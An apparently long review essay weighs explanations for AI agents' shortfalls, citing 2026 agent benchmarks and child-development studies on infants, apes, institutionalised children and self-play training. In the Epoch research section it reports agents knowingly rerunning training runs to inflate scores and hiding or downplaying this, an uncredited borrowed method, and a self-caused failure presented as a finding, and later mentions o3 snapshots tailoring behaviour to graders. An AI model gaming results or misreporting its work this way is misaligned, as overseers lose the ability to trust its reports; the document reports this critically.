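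The setup matters so much because it determines what the model remembers. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) explains that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and eventually older actions too. A person in that position would see their last few moves but not know why they had made them. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed the older material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building agents, notes that the adapter behind GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% also preserved reasoning between steps. It considers this fair if the product normally works that way, but objects to a chart that compares the result with older models' scores under worse conditions.

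A defender of the body claim might suspect that people did so well at first because they have spent their lives looking at objects and moving them around. *DiG-bench* (2026) offers some support for this. It adapts five ARC-AGI-3 games into text games that follow the original logic as closely as possible but use short strings of characters instead of grids. The human advantage in the number of steps did not reappear in these versions. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is crude, because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial and can't be turned into text exactly. But if people's advantage did come from visual and spatial experience, models have since caught up without getting that experience through a body of their own.

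The games test only part of agency. Each game's designer decides what counts as winning, and the player has to work it out. The score doesn't measure whether a player can choose between two worthwhile goals or notice that a goal is no longer worth the effort. According to MindStudio, the ARC Prize team has cautioned that a perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence, though it described GPT-6 Astra's result as a real step change in interactive reasoning.

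### Office work and research

The research group Epoch AI tests agents on tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, drafting short articles and planning research projects. It grades them by the standard it applies to its staff, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the agent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October 2026 the two best of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They add that every piece of that work would have gone back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

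The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that involve judgment. In a pilot experiment testing other models, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for the models' answers so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced an overcrowded chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time and now does some of this work in practice.

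In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

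An agent showed the same weakness when giving tax advice. *DAYJOB* (2026), by the data company Surge AI, describes a test in which a client called Anna asked whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly told her that either date would satisfy the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that, three years after moving out, she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. Anna hadn't asked about the deadline, but a good adviser would have mentioned it because sales sometimes fall through.

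In Epoch's hardest test so far, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of further training a language model. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper on that method, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Fable 5's method didn't help. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training, and Sol seems to have put it together from methods it already knew.

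Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Their transcripts show that they did this knowingly. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out.

Newer models did better, largely because they had probably read the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of the human method, which it didn't credit. Fable 5.1 began to implement the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. So even agents that had the right idea had trouble carrying it out. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) found something similar on two unpublished research questions. Agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally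 worked on the questions rejected both results. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast, and Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out after their study.

### Agents left to run a business

In the longest trials, agents ran small businesses, with less impressive results than on freelance projects. The Stockholm café was still losing money after seven months. Poor records and missing facts may explain some of its mistakes, but other errors in these trials came from misreading people.

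In *AIs and Humans with Agency* (2026), the mathematician David Mumford discusses an AI agent that ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office. As a joke, an employee asked it for a one-inch cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal. The agent concluded that employees wanted such things, ordered a supply of cubes and lost money on them. Mumford argues that agents which pursue narrow goals without a deep understanding of people will produce bad outcomes. He argues that a workplace agent needs to understand that others have thoughts and intentions of their own, as children come to understand at around four or five.

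That is a plausible reading, but the agent could also have avoided most of the damage with ordinary business sense. One request is weak evidence of demand, whether or not the customer is joking, and a cautious shopkeeper would have ordered one cube and waited. The agent was also an early one, and nobody has rerun the prank on the models of late 2026. Current models find hidden goals in unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do, so they may well do better with customers too. But feedback is much slower in business than in the ARC-AGI-3 games, which show the result of every action immediately. A shopkeeper may need weeks to find out that tungsten cubes don't sell.

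### What desk work can and cannot rule out

AI agents' failures at desk work can't come from lacking a body while doing it. The professional who redesigned the bathroom had the same scanned plan, photos and measurements as the agents, and Epoch's staff do their research on computers. Agents are still clumsy with graphical programs, which people operate with their eyes and hands. But this clumsiness is a lack of skill, because screenshots and a simulated mouse let an agent reach everything the job requires.

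Having a body could still matter during learning. A jeweller has probably snagged a ring on a jumper, and may know from this how a prong should feel. According to the Center for AI Safety, Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts but had crude, rounded prongs, a mistake one would expect from a designer who has never handled a ring. Most of the failures at Epoch are different. Handling objects does not teach a researcher that a run with no answer may point to a badly chosen setting. A lack of bodily experience might therefore explain some of the errors in design and architecture, but probably not the errors of judgment in research. A breakdown of the roughly 141 projects on which Fable 5.2 fell short would show how common each kind of error is.

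The 99 good projects contradict the view that every competent worker must have learned through a body of its own, at least for these kinds of work. They don't show that learning can do without bodies altogether, because people with bodies wrote the text, took the photographs and drew the floor plans that the models learned from. A model that has never walked into a door can learn from a plumber's advice that a door needs room to swing open. Producing such training data may well require a body, but that can't explain why today's agents fall short, because they all have the data.

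The same evidence challenges the social-needs claim. Fable 5.2 doesn't need the $600 and has no reputation among clients to protect, yet it did as well as the professional on two in five projects. It may have picked up the standards of the people who wrote its training text, who did have needs and reputations. Still, anyone who thinks an agent must have needs of its own to do good professional work has to explain those projects, and AI agents may match professionals on more projects next year.

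### Where the improvement came from

The mildest version of the training-objective explanation is that AI falls short because its training lacks reward. This explanation would have much stronger support if reward training accounted for most of the rise in agents' scores. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much it contributed, because developers seldom publish what they changed between versions. For example, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 differ by 23 points on the Remote Labor Index, and the public figures don't show why.

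GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its ARC-AGI-3 score when testers let it keep its notes, with no change to its parameters or training. A large part of the shortfall in its original score of 13.3% therefore came from losing its notes, not from its training objective or lack of a body. GPT-6.2 Astra's 30 extra points on the adapted setup probably have a similar cause. Under the original conditions, scores still rose from under 1% to between 70% and 79% within eight months, so the models themselves must also have improved a great deal.

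The critic in the Remote Labor Index is another addition that works without retraining. It gives the agent feedback that a demanding client would send the work back. The Center for AI Safety reports that the critic improves the results but not by how much. A proponent of the social-needs claim could argue that human freelancers get this feedback from other people, and that the agent needs it because it doesn't care whether the client is happy. But the critic is also software with nothing at stake. If it can supply much of what is missing, the agent would benefit more from criticism than from having needs of its own.

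Reward training may also cause some of the remaining failures. GPT-5.5's picture of a bathroom and the repeated training runs in Epoch's experiment both made poor work look better to its judges. Højmark and colleagues found that late snapshots of o3 adjusted their behaviour to what they believed the grader wanted, and these agents may have learned something similar. Owen and Bye, however, say it is unclear how far the reruns reflect deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Human researchers whose careers are at stake also rerun analyses until one comes out well, so having needs and colleagues does not reliably prevent this.

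A controlled experiment could measure how much the training objective matters. A developer would make two copies of one partly trained model. One copy would learn from recordings of good professional work, and the other from rewards for its own attempts at the same jobs. Both would then get the same tools, memory and budget. This would be expensive with models of the size that matters here, and a company that mainly wants a better product has little reason to train the copy it expects to be worse.

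### Learning too slowly, or not at all

Another explanation for the remaining gap is that current systems learn inefficiently and stop learning once they are in use. The first problem is low sample efficiency, which means that they improve little from a given amount of experience. A leading model is trained on trillions of words, whereas a child hears perhaps tens of millions before starting school. The second is a lack of continual learning, which is the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends, as a new employee does over the first year.

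This explanation fits the contrast between freelance projects and running a shop. The brief and files contain most of what a freelance job requires, while a shopkeeper learns from months of small results that nobody has written down. It also fits a test reported in July by Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), in which AI systems played a complex board game repeatedly and struggled to learn from experience. In an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that the best models had gone from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty in only six months. But this progress came from one model replacing another, whereas a human player would have improved by playing.

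Perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against the simplest form of the slow-learning explanation. The benchmark compares how many actions agents and people need to master something new, and GPT-6.2 Astra did at least as well as the human baseline. This shows that a model can learn very efficiently within a single session, even though its parameters don't change. If slow learning is the problem, it must be slow learning over weeks, or slow learning of things that are harder to observe than the rules of a small game.

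Some of Epoch's results don't fit well either. Fable 5.1 had seen many examples of good charts before it made its cluttered one. It also knew the human researchers' training method but gave up on it. In that case, it may have lacked persistence, or the judgment to tell a bad idea from a bad first implementation, which human researchers acquire over years of failed experiments. Continual learning might eventually provide that judgment, but it wouldn't by itself stop an agent from hiding its reruns, and could make the agent better at hiding them if the reward stayed the same.

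The explanation also overlaps with the social-needs claim. Epoch's designer knows how much to leave out of a chart partly because colleagues have sent back crowded ones. The designer also has reasons to care what those colleagues think. Testing an agent that learned permanently from such corrections, but had nothing to gain or lose by them, would show whether the designer needed the colleagues' approval to learn this or only their comments.

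## How children become competent by getting what they need from others

Like Epoch's designer, children learn from people whose goodwill they also depend on. The parent who corrects a toddler's pronunciation of "juice" usually pours the juice too. According to the social-needs claim, people become competent because of this dependence. Psychologists have tested parts of this claim on infants, apes and children who started life in institutions.

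### From reaching to asking

The claim works as a chain:

1. An infant has needs that it cannot meet alone.
2. It cries, looks or reaches, and somebody responds.
3. The response depends on the signal, so the infant learns which signals get which results.
4. It refines the signals into gestures and then into words.
5. The older child learns plans and roles that other people reward.

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky said that a child's path to an object "passes through another person". Kliesch (2025), in *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans*, quotes this remark and argues that it holds because human infants see, hear and learn well for months before they can move around. A young chimpanzee can soon go and get what it wants, but a human infant has to get somebody else to fetch it.

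Pointing may begin when an infant reaches for a toy that is too far away, and a caregiver treats the failed reach as a request and hands the toy over. After enough of these episodes, the infant can hold out an arm without seriously trying to grasp anything. Apes raised in human families, with caregivers who respond just as reliably, also learn to point. Children later point at things they don't want, such as a passing dog, to share their interest in them. Kliesch counts learning the names of things among a child's "epistemic needs", but this stretches the term, since a child can go a long time without the word "dog" and come to no harm.

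The American psychologist Jerome Bruner was more interested in what caregivers contribute. His 1983 book *Child's Talk*, which Kennington (2023) summarises in *On the Computational Modeling of Meaning*, describes infants who respond to faces, voices and gestures from the start, and mothers who keep track of their progress and adjust to it. Mothers even hold conversations with babies who can't talk, pausing long enough for a reply. Kennington also reports an older observation that children want affection and intimacy from their caregivers, and that this may partly explain why they start to speak. If those are needs, only another person can meet them, and the chain doesn't have to start with hunger.

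According to the psychologist Michael Tomasello, children move from gestures to words using two skills. Intention reading means working out what a speaker is trying to convey, and pattern finding means comparing phrases to see what they have in common. *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?* (Beuls and Van Eecke, 2024) gives an example. A child hears "bear-gone" as a stuffed bear disappears, and guesses from the situation that the phrase describes what just happened. Later a ball rolls out of sight and somebody says "ball-gone". The child can now work out that "bear" and "ball" name the toys and that "gone" can follow the name of anything that has disappeared. When a parent asks for the bear with "gimme-bear", the child already knows "bear" and can guess what "gimme" means.

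Children sometimes guess wrong. A Flemish toddler heard adults say "goed weekend" when they left the day-care centre, and started saying it at home before leaving the room for a few minutes. Over time, children keep the phrases that get a message across and drop the rest, whereas a model in its first stage of training only has to predict messages between other people. But need plays little part in this example. Only "gimme-bear" is about getting something, and there the parent wants it, not the child.

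### Mandarin from a person and from a screen

Between 6 and 12 months, infants get much worse at telling apart speech sounds that their own language doesn't distinguish. *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether contact with a foreign language could reverse this decline, and whether the contact had to be with a person.

They assigned 32 American nine-month-olds at random to hear either Mandarin or English. Each infant was to attend 12 sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks, about five hours in total. Native speakers read from children's books, played with toys, made eye contact and used the infant's name. In the test afterwards, the infants heard one Mandarin syllable over and over. If they turned their head when it changed to a similar one, a mechanical toy came to life, such as a bear pounding a drum. The score averages two rates:

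score = (share of changes the infant turned to + share of non-changes the infant ignored) / 2

An infant who always turned its head, or never did, would score 50%. The Mandarin group averaged 65.7% and the English group 56.7%. The researchers detected no difference between the Mandarin group and infants in Taiwan who had heard Mandarin all their lives.

In a second experiment, another 32 infants heard Mandarin on professionally made DVDs of the same speakers with the same books and toys. Half saw and heard the speakers, and the other half only heard them. These infants heard about 50% more syllables than the live group, but did no better than those who had heard only English.

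The groups were small. In the first experiment, 11 of the 32 infants dropped out, leaving 10 in the Mandarin group. The researchers also randomized infants only within each experiment, not between live speakers and recordings. Attention may explain part of the difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, an observer rated the infants' attention at 3.5 with a live Mandarin speaker, 2.8 with the video and 1.5 with the sound alone. But the video group paid far more attention than the sound-only group and learned no more.

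The live speaker clearly helped the infants learn, even though they had no need for Mandarin and would have got the same stories and toys if they had learned nothing. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a live person holds an infant's attention and motivates it to learn. The speaker's gaze also shows which toy a word refers to, which may help the infant pick out words in continuous speech.

Infants don't always need a person even for this kind of learning. Zhao and Kuhl (2017) note that infants in laboratory experiments can pick up patterns in new speech sounds within two minutes of exposure. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites infants of 8 to 10 months who regained their sensitivity to faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and 12-month-olds who regained their sensitivity to foreign rhythms from a CD that played at home while their parents went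 about their day. A person may matter most when the input is messy, as it was for infants who had to learn a contrast between two syllables from 33,000 syllables of ordinary speech.

### Babbling for a smile

Experiments on babbling test more directly whether infants learn which signals get results. In 2003 the psychologists Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West studied eight-month-olds with their mothers. Some mothers smiled at and touched their infant right after it made a sound. The others did the same on a schedule taken from the first group, so their infants got as much affection, but at moments unrelated to their own sounds. Science News' *Babble Rousers* reports that well-timed touches and smiles led to more complex, speech-like sounds. Since the touches and smiles gave the infants no sounds to copy, they were probably repeating what had worked, which is a very simple form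 of reinforcement learning.

In a follow-up, *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008), mothers responded with speech to the babbling of infants aged nine and a half months. According to the review *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, some mothers answered each babble with a drawn-out vowel and others with a word that alternated consonants and vowels. The infants soon produced more of whichever pattern they heard. Infants who heard their mother's responses out of step with their babbling did not pick up her patterns, so timing affects imitation as well as reward.

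Birds can learn from a listener's reaction too. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* describes how female cowbirds flick a wing after hearing a song they like, which influences what young males learn to sing. But social reward may be only one way to learn to vocalise. *Exploratory dynamics of vocal foraging during infant-caregiver communication* reports that computer models can reproduce infants' vocal learning with some combination of exploration, imitation and rewards, which can be social or come from within the learner.

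A recording can sometimes take the place of a live partner. Young zebra finches normally have to interact with a tutor bird to learn its song, but Kuhl and colleagues cite experiments in which the finches learned a recorded song that they could play by pressing a key. Researchers also used a loudspeaker to answer infant marmosets' calls with recordings of their parents, often for one twin and seldom for the other. *A mechanism for punctuating equilibria during mammalian vocal development* reports that well-timed answers had the same effect on the infants' calls whether they came from a real parent or a recording.

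Something similar holds for older children. Nautilus' *When Kids Talk to Machines* (2024) describes a study in which children aged 3 to 6 answered a bot's questions during a story. They understood the story as well as children who discussed it with a parent, and better than children who only listened. But to make the comparison fair, the researchers had the adults follow a script or imitate the bot, which removes much of what a parent might add.

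Children seem to need more from a partner to learn what a word refers to. In an experiment that Nautilus also describes, an adult looked into a bucket and said "It's a modi!" while a toddler of 16 to 19 months was looking at a different toy. Most toddlers checked where the adult was looking and took the word to mean the object in the bucket. Children are reluctant to link a word to the object they're looking at when a disembodied voice says it. In another study, children followed a robot's gaze but didn't learn the name it gave the object, which may have been because they doubted that the robot meant anything by it.

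None of this establishes that the infants were trying to meet a need. The eight-month-olds worked for smiles and touches, but these might be rewarding in the same way that a drumming toy bear is. One difference is that a need can be satisfied. If smiles meet a need for company, an infant that has just had an hour of cuddling should try less hard for a smile than one that has been alone. Experimenters could easily vary how much company infants have beforehand, much as they vary hunger in animal studies, but in these experiments they held it constant or left it to chance.

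### Toddlers and apes on the same tasks

Apes have bodies and needs, and a social life of their own, so they help to show what is different about human children. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 kinds of task to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The team, which included Tomasello, wanted to know whether people are simply more intelligent than other apes or have a particular talent for learning from one another. These are the shares of correct responses:

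| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Following a person's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

On physical tasks, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, the children were no better than the chimpanzees overall. They were much worse at using a stick to get something out of reach, perhaps because a two-year-old at home would ask an adult to get it. Their largest advantage was in copying a solution somebody had just shown them.

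This fits the view that children gain their advantage by learning from people. It also suggests that needs and a body are probably not enough, because chimpanzees have both. But the apes matched the children at gesturing for a reward, the task most like asking for what one needs. The children stood out at learning from others, which a learner can do without wanting anything from them. Herrmann and colleagues also mention that domestic dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. Dogs depend on people for food and company and read their cues well, yet they don't make long-term plans, so social skill cannot be the whole explanation.

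In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) consider the comparison unfair. They list nine studies, including Herrmann's, in which the children and apes differed in much more than species. The apes sat behind mesh or bars, and most had grown up in institutions without everyday practice in human pointing and giving. The children came from ordinary homes. The apes in Herrmann's study were also 3 to 21 years old, so the two groups did not overlap in age.

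These details can change a result. In one of the nine studies, about half of the one-year-olds pointed at a toy less than 2 metres away without moving closer, while every ape crossed a 6-metre space before gesturing towards food. When Leavens and others presented food to 166 chimpanzees at distances like those in the children's test, about half of them gestured from where they were. In another of the studies, the two apes that had grown up among people used a pointing gesture to find hidden objects about as well as the children did.

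Herrmann and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They argue that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that apes did better with their own species than with human testers. They also acknowledge that the children beat the apes at some physical tasks involving hidden causes, such as inferring from a noise where a reward was. People might therefore be special in understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The argument about fair standards continues. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, a 2026 review, describes the complaint that researchers demand proof of imitation or teaching from apes but assume it in people.

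The critics' version would support the social-needs claim at least as well as the original. If apes do better after growing up among people, their upbringing accounts for some of the difference that Herrmann and colleagues attribute to evolution. But it can't account for all of it. According to Kliesch, chimpanzees in human families learned many social and cultural skills but never reached full human abilities, although the evidence is largely anecdotal.

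### Growing up without a family

Researchers cannot ethically take infants from responsive caregivers to study the effects. But Romania's state institutions held tens of thousands of children, and foster care was scarce. In 2001 the Bucharest Early Intervention Project began a trial with 136 of these children, who were 22 months old on average. The researchers set up and paid for a network of foster families, and randomly assigned each child either to join one or to remain in the usual system of care.

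*Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports results at age 18 for 95 of the children. The foster group had an average IQ of 73.5, and the group in usual care 64.7. After adjustment the difference was 9 points, with a standard error of 4, so the true effect could plausibly lie between 1 and 17 points. Any effect at that age is striking, because the project had handed over the foster network almost 14 years earlier and the benefits of such programmes usually fade.

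But Romanian teenagers who had never lived in an institution averaged 94.8, so foster care closed less than a third of the gap. Those teenagers may also have differed in other ways, such as in their mothers' care during pregnancy, so institutions may not have caused the whole gap.

The researchers then tested which factors might explain the benefit of foster care. The quality of caregiving in early childhood statistically accounted for 49% of it, and the security of the child's attachment to a caregiver for 71%. These shares overlap because better care also makes attachment more secure. Height, weight, head circumference and response to stress did not account for a significant part of the benefit. Neither did motor development, which a defender of the body claim might have expected to matter.

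This analysis is less secure than the trial itself, because children were randomly assigned to foster care but not to more or less warm and attentive families. A bright, responsive child may also bring out better care. Humphreys and colleagues say they cannot rule out the influence of nutrition, schools or neighbourhoods. Even if the relationship was the cause, it included comfort, conversation and play as well as responses to the child's signals, and the trial couldn't separate their effects.

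An IQ test is also a poor measure of agency, because the examiner sets every goal. The foster children gained most in verbal comprehension, at 11 points. Their working memory, which people need to keep a plan in mind, rose by 8 points, but this narrowly missed statistical significance. The trial is good evidence that children need a family to think well, but it doesn't show whether the foster children also became better at choosing goals and sticking to them.

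### A language without teachers

Until the late 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua lived with hearing relatives and had no sign language in common. Each family used its own gestures, known as homesign. Then the government opened special schools in Managua that brought hundreds of deaf children together. The teachers tried to teach them spoken Spanish and lip-reading, mostly without success. The children pooled their gestures in the playground and on the bus. Within a few years, younger arrivals had turned these gestures into a language with its own grammar, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language.

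The homesigning children already had needs and families who responded to their signals, but this had given them only a limited set of gestures. To develop a full language, they needed a community whose members used the same signs with one another. They can't have copied the language from adults, because no adult knew it. This supports the idea that people build language by trying to communicate, rather than only absorbing it. But interaction on a playground differs from feeding, since the children presumably wanted company, jokes and gossip more than food.

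Talking to others also seems to have taught them about other minds. The psychologists Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested the first generation of signers as adults and found that they were worse than younger signers at predicting what a person with a mistaken belief would do. Over the next two years, the older signers improved as they learned more signs for thinking and knowing.

Some deaf Nicaraguans never joined this community. Elizabet Spaepen, Marie Coppola and colleagues studied adult homesigners who held jobs and earned money but didn't reliably hold up the right number of fingers for groups of more than three things. They would have had to learn counting from other people. They could get through working life without counting or a conventional language, but they still needed other people, since they had grown up in families and had employers.

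### What infants already have

The chain starts with a helpless infant, but helpless infants can still know things. Object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight, is a basic part of acting in the world. The social-needs claim would explain a good deal more if infants had to learn object permanence from the people around them.

Experiments on newborn chicks suggest that an animal can have object permanence without being taught. Justin Wood's laboratory hatches chicks in darkness and then moves them to a room with video screens, so that the experimenters control everything the chicks see, as Byrnes explains in *Woods' new preprint on object permanence*. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) showed some chicks thousands of events that violated object permanence and none that obeyed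 it. These chicks still behaved as if hidden objects continued to exist, just like chicks that had seen normal events. The researchers conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and resists contrary evidence.

Chicks walk soon after hatching and people don't, so human infants may depend more on experience. Still, the result shows that a brain can have some physical knowledge before it has dealt with caregivers or objects. This complicates both explanations of AI's shortcomings, because if evolution supplied part of human competence, neither a childhood among people nor a body would necessarily give that part to a machine.

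Evolution may have supplied social drives as well. Kliesch notes that newborns prefer faces, and that the preference persists even when infants see no faces in their first months. Theorists disagree about how much more is built in. According to the theory of natural pedagogy, evolution made infants especially receptive to information that comes with eye contact or baby talk. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks that people learn from others with the same general mechanisms as other animals, and that culture has built the rest on small differences such as greater tolerance and attention. Kliesch has a similar view but gives the main role to infants' long dependence on caregivers. Chimpanzee infants also prefer faces that look straight at them, so that preference alone can't explain how humans differ from chimpanzees.

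Innate social drives would be compatible with the chain, and would explain why infants take part in it and why they babble to get a smile. But they would change the practical lesson for AI. A child may copy an older sister because she knows where the biscuits are, which serves a need the child already had. The same child may copy her haircut out of admiration, and then the social drive itself creates the goal. A machine that grew up among people would have no reason to care about their approval unless its developers had made approval rewarding, just as Byrnes's pure predictor with a hunger signal had no reason to ask for food.

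### Ordering a cake a week ahead

None of these experiments tests the last step, where people learn to make long-term plans. Schmied makes the boldest claim about this step, that people pick up planning from one another. In his cake example, he thinks the person who orders ahead vividly imagines only the eating, and relies on received wisdom, something like "if you order it, it will come", to connect ordering with eating. Schmied likes cake too, but had never thought of ordering food a week ahead, because nobody around him had made it seem like a thing to do.

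In a more ordinary case, many students start looking at universities towards the end of school because everyone else does, or because it suits the kind of person they want to be, even though they seem to be planning a career. In Silicon Valley, founding a company brings status, and people who become founders also take on the habits of the role, such as working hard and asking for help. They may then seem to have a talent for pursuing goals.

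A reader objected by describing their move to the UK. They had worked out which visa to apply for, arranged their graduation date to fit, read about other applicants' experiences to estimate their chances, and written the application to match how officials probably score it. Schmied replied that people learn to do each of these things because they want to be diligent or clever, or to know how to get their way. For example, he had often heard the name of the Congo's capital but never remembered it, because knowing it wasn't part of who he wanted to be.

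This reply explains why the reader had the ingredients of the plan, but not how the reader combined them for a situation that nobody had demonstrated, with dates and obstacles specific to one person. Any plan could probably also be traced to some wish to be impressive. Schmied concedes that frames as abstract as his are "usually not strictly falsifiable".

People learn some things without help. Kliesch mentions that two-month-olds learn to move a mobile above the crib by kicking a foot. Schmied accepts such cases, as he did with solitaire, so the dispute is about results that take weeks. One reader suggested that the brain might get there in stages. When reasoning works on a short plan, the brain relies on it more and tries it on longer ones. Schmied asked what this reasoning faculty was, which is a fair question but doesn't refute the suggestion. Another reader said people learn chess partly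 from others and partly on their own. Beginners hear from others that they should look several moves ahead, then find out by playing which ways of doing so work.

The mixture is the most plausible of these views. Other people supply methods that nobody would discover alone in a lifetime, and individuals adapt them by trial and error when they can see the results soon enough. Preparing for the distant future doesn't have to depend on approval, since squirrels bury nuts for the winter without it, but squirrels can't apply that strategy to anything else.

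If Schmied is even partly right, an AI system could learn much of human planning from text, without having needs. One of his readers pointed out that language models did learn to plan in roughly this way, first picking up from human text how a line of reasoning usually goes and then improving with some reward training. But the text seldom records the months of approval and annoyance that lead a community to decide which habits to keep.

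## Training AI systems in social games

Developers could give AI systems some of that experience directly by training them among other agents. If the social-needs claim is right, the skills the systems learn should still be useful after the game ends.

### Other learners as a source of new problems

*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI has become so good at absorbing data that new data is now in short supply. For example, a system that had learned everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped to start quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. Reinforcement learning produces new data, but a lone learner in a small world tends to find something that works and repeat it, so it stops seeing anything new. In a large world, the next useful behaviour may be so complicated that the learner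 almost never finds it by chance.

Other learners help with both problems. When two beginners play each other, each wins sometimes and can learn from it, whereas a beginner who only played a grandmaster would lose every game. If one beginner finds a good opening, the other has to find an answer, which makes the opening less useful. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues compare this to cheetahs and their prey, which have made each other faster. Crowding can have a similar effect, because an agent that competes with many others for the same food does better if it finds food they have overlooked. Each learner's progress changes the task for the others, so nobody has to design new tasks.

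But the process can stall. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, strong players end up with a small set of strategies that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Agents can also copy others instead of inventing when invention takes a lot of effort. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues expect more from groups whose members know one another, form alliances, catch cheats and pass on what they learn through language. They acknowledge that each mechanism has had only partial success in AI so far, and propose combining them.

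Their argument overlaps with the social-needs claim but requires less of other agents. They matter because they keep changing the problem, and they don't have to provide anything the learner needs. A program that produced increasingly hard puzzles might have the same effect.

In 2019, agents trained in a population reached human level at Capture the Flag, a team game in a simulated 3D world. AlphaStar, which rivalled champion players of the strategy game StarCraft II, practised against several pools of opponents, each of which forced it to learn particular strategies. In 2022, CICERO combined a language model with a separate planning program to reach human level at Diplomacy, where players negotiate alliances in ordinary language. Developers built these systems to win particular games, so success at those games is weak evidence about other tasks. More recent work focuses more on unfamiliar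 partners. *PopGen* (2026), for example, uses a language model to create varied partners for games such as the cooking game Overcooked, then tests the trained agent with partners it has never encountered.

### How a language model plays against itself

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on three small games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified poker with three cards) and a negotiation over resources. Training repeats the following steps:

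1. The training program picks a game, and the same model plays both sides. Its instructions tell it which side it is on.
2. The model reads the position, writes out its reasoning and names a move. The program makes the move and gives the new position to the other side.
3. At the end, the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. No move earns anything before then.
4. The program subtracts the average result for that side of that game.
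5. The program adjusts the model's parameters. Whatever the model wrote becomes more likely if its side did better than average, and less likely if it did worse.
6. The updated model plays itself again, so both sides have changed.

Subtracting the average matters because the two sides rarely have equal chances of winning. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.4 and the second averages −0.4. A win then counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. When Liu and colleagues left out the subtraction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its scores on general reasoning tests fell.

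### What carries over from the games

With the correction, self-play improved results on eight tests of mathematics and general knowledge unrelated to the games. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with imitation, in which the same models copied 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Model | Before training | After copying games | After self-play |
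|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The model's average win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 18.7% to 59.5% across the three training games and three new ones. This gain is less impressive given that a comparison model with general instruction-following training, but no self-play on these games, averaged 57.6%. The model also started from a low level. Before training, it did worse than a random player at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, perhaps because it often failed to give a valid move.

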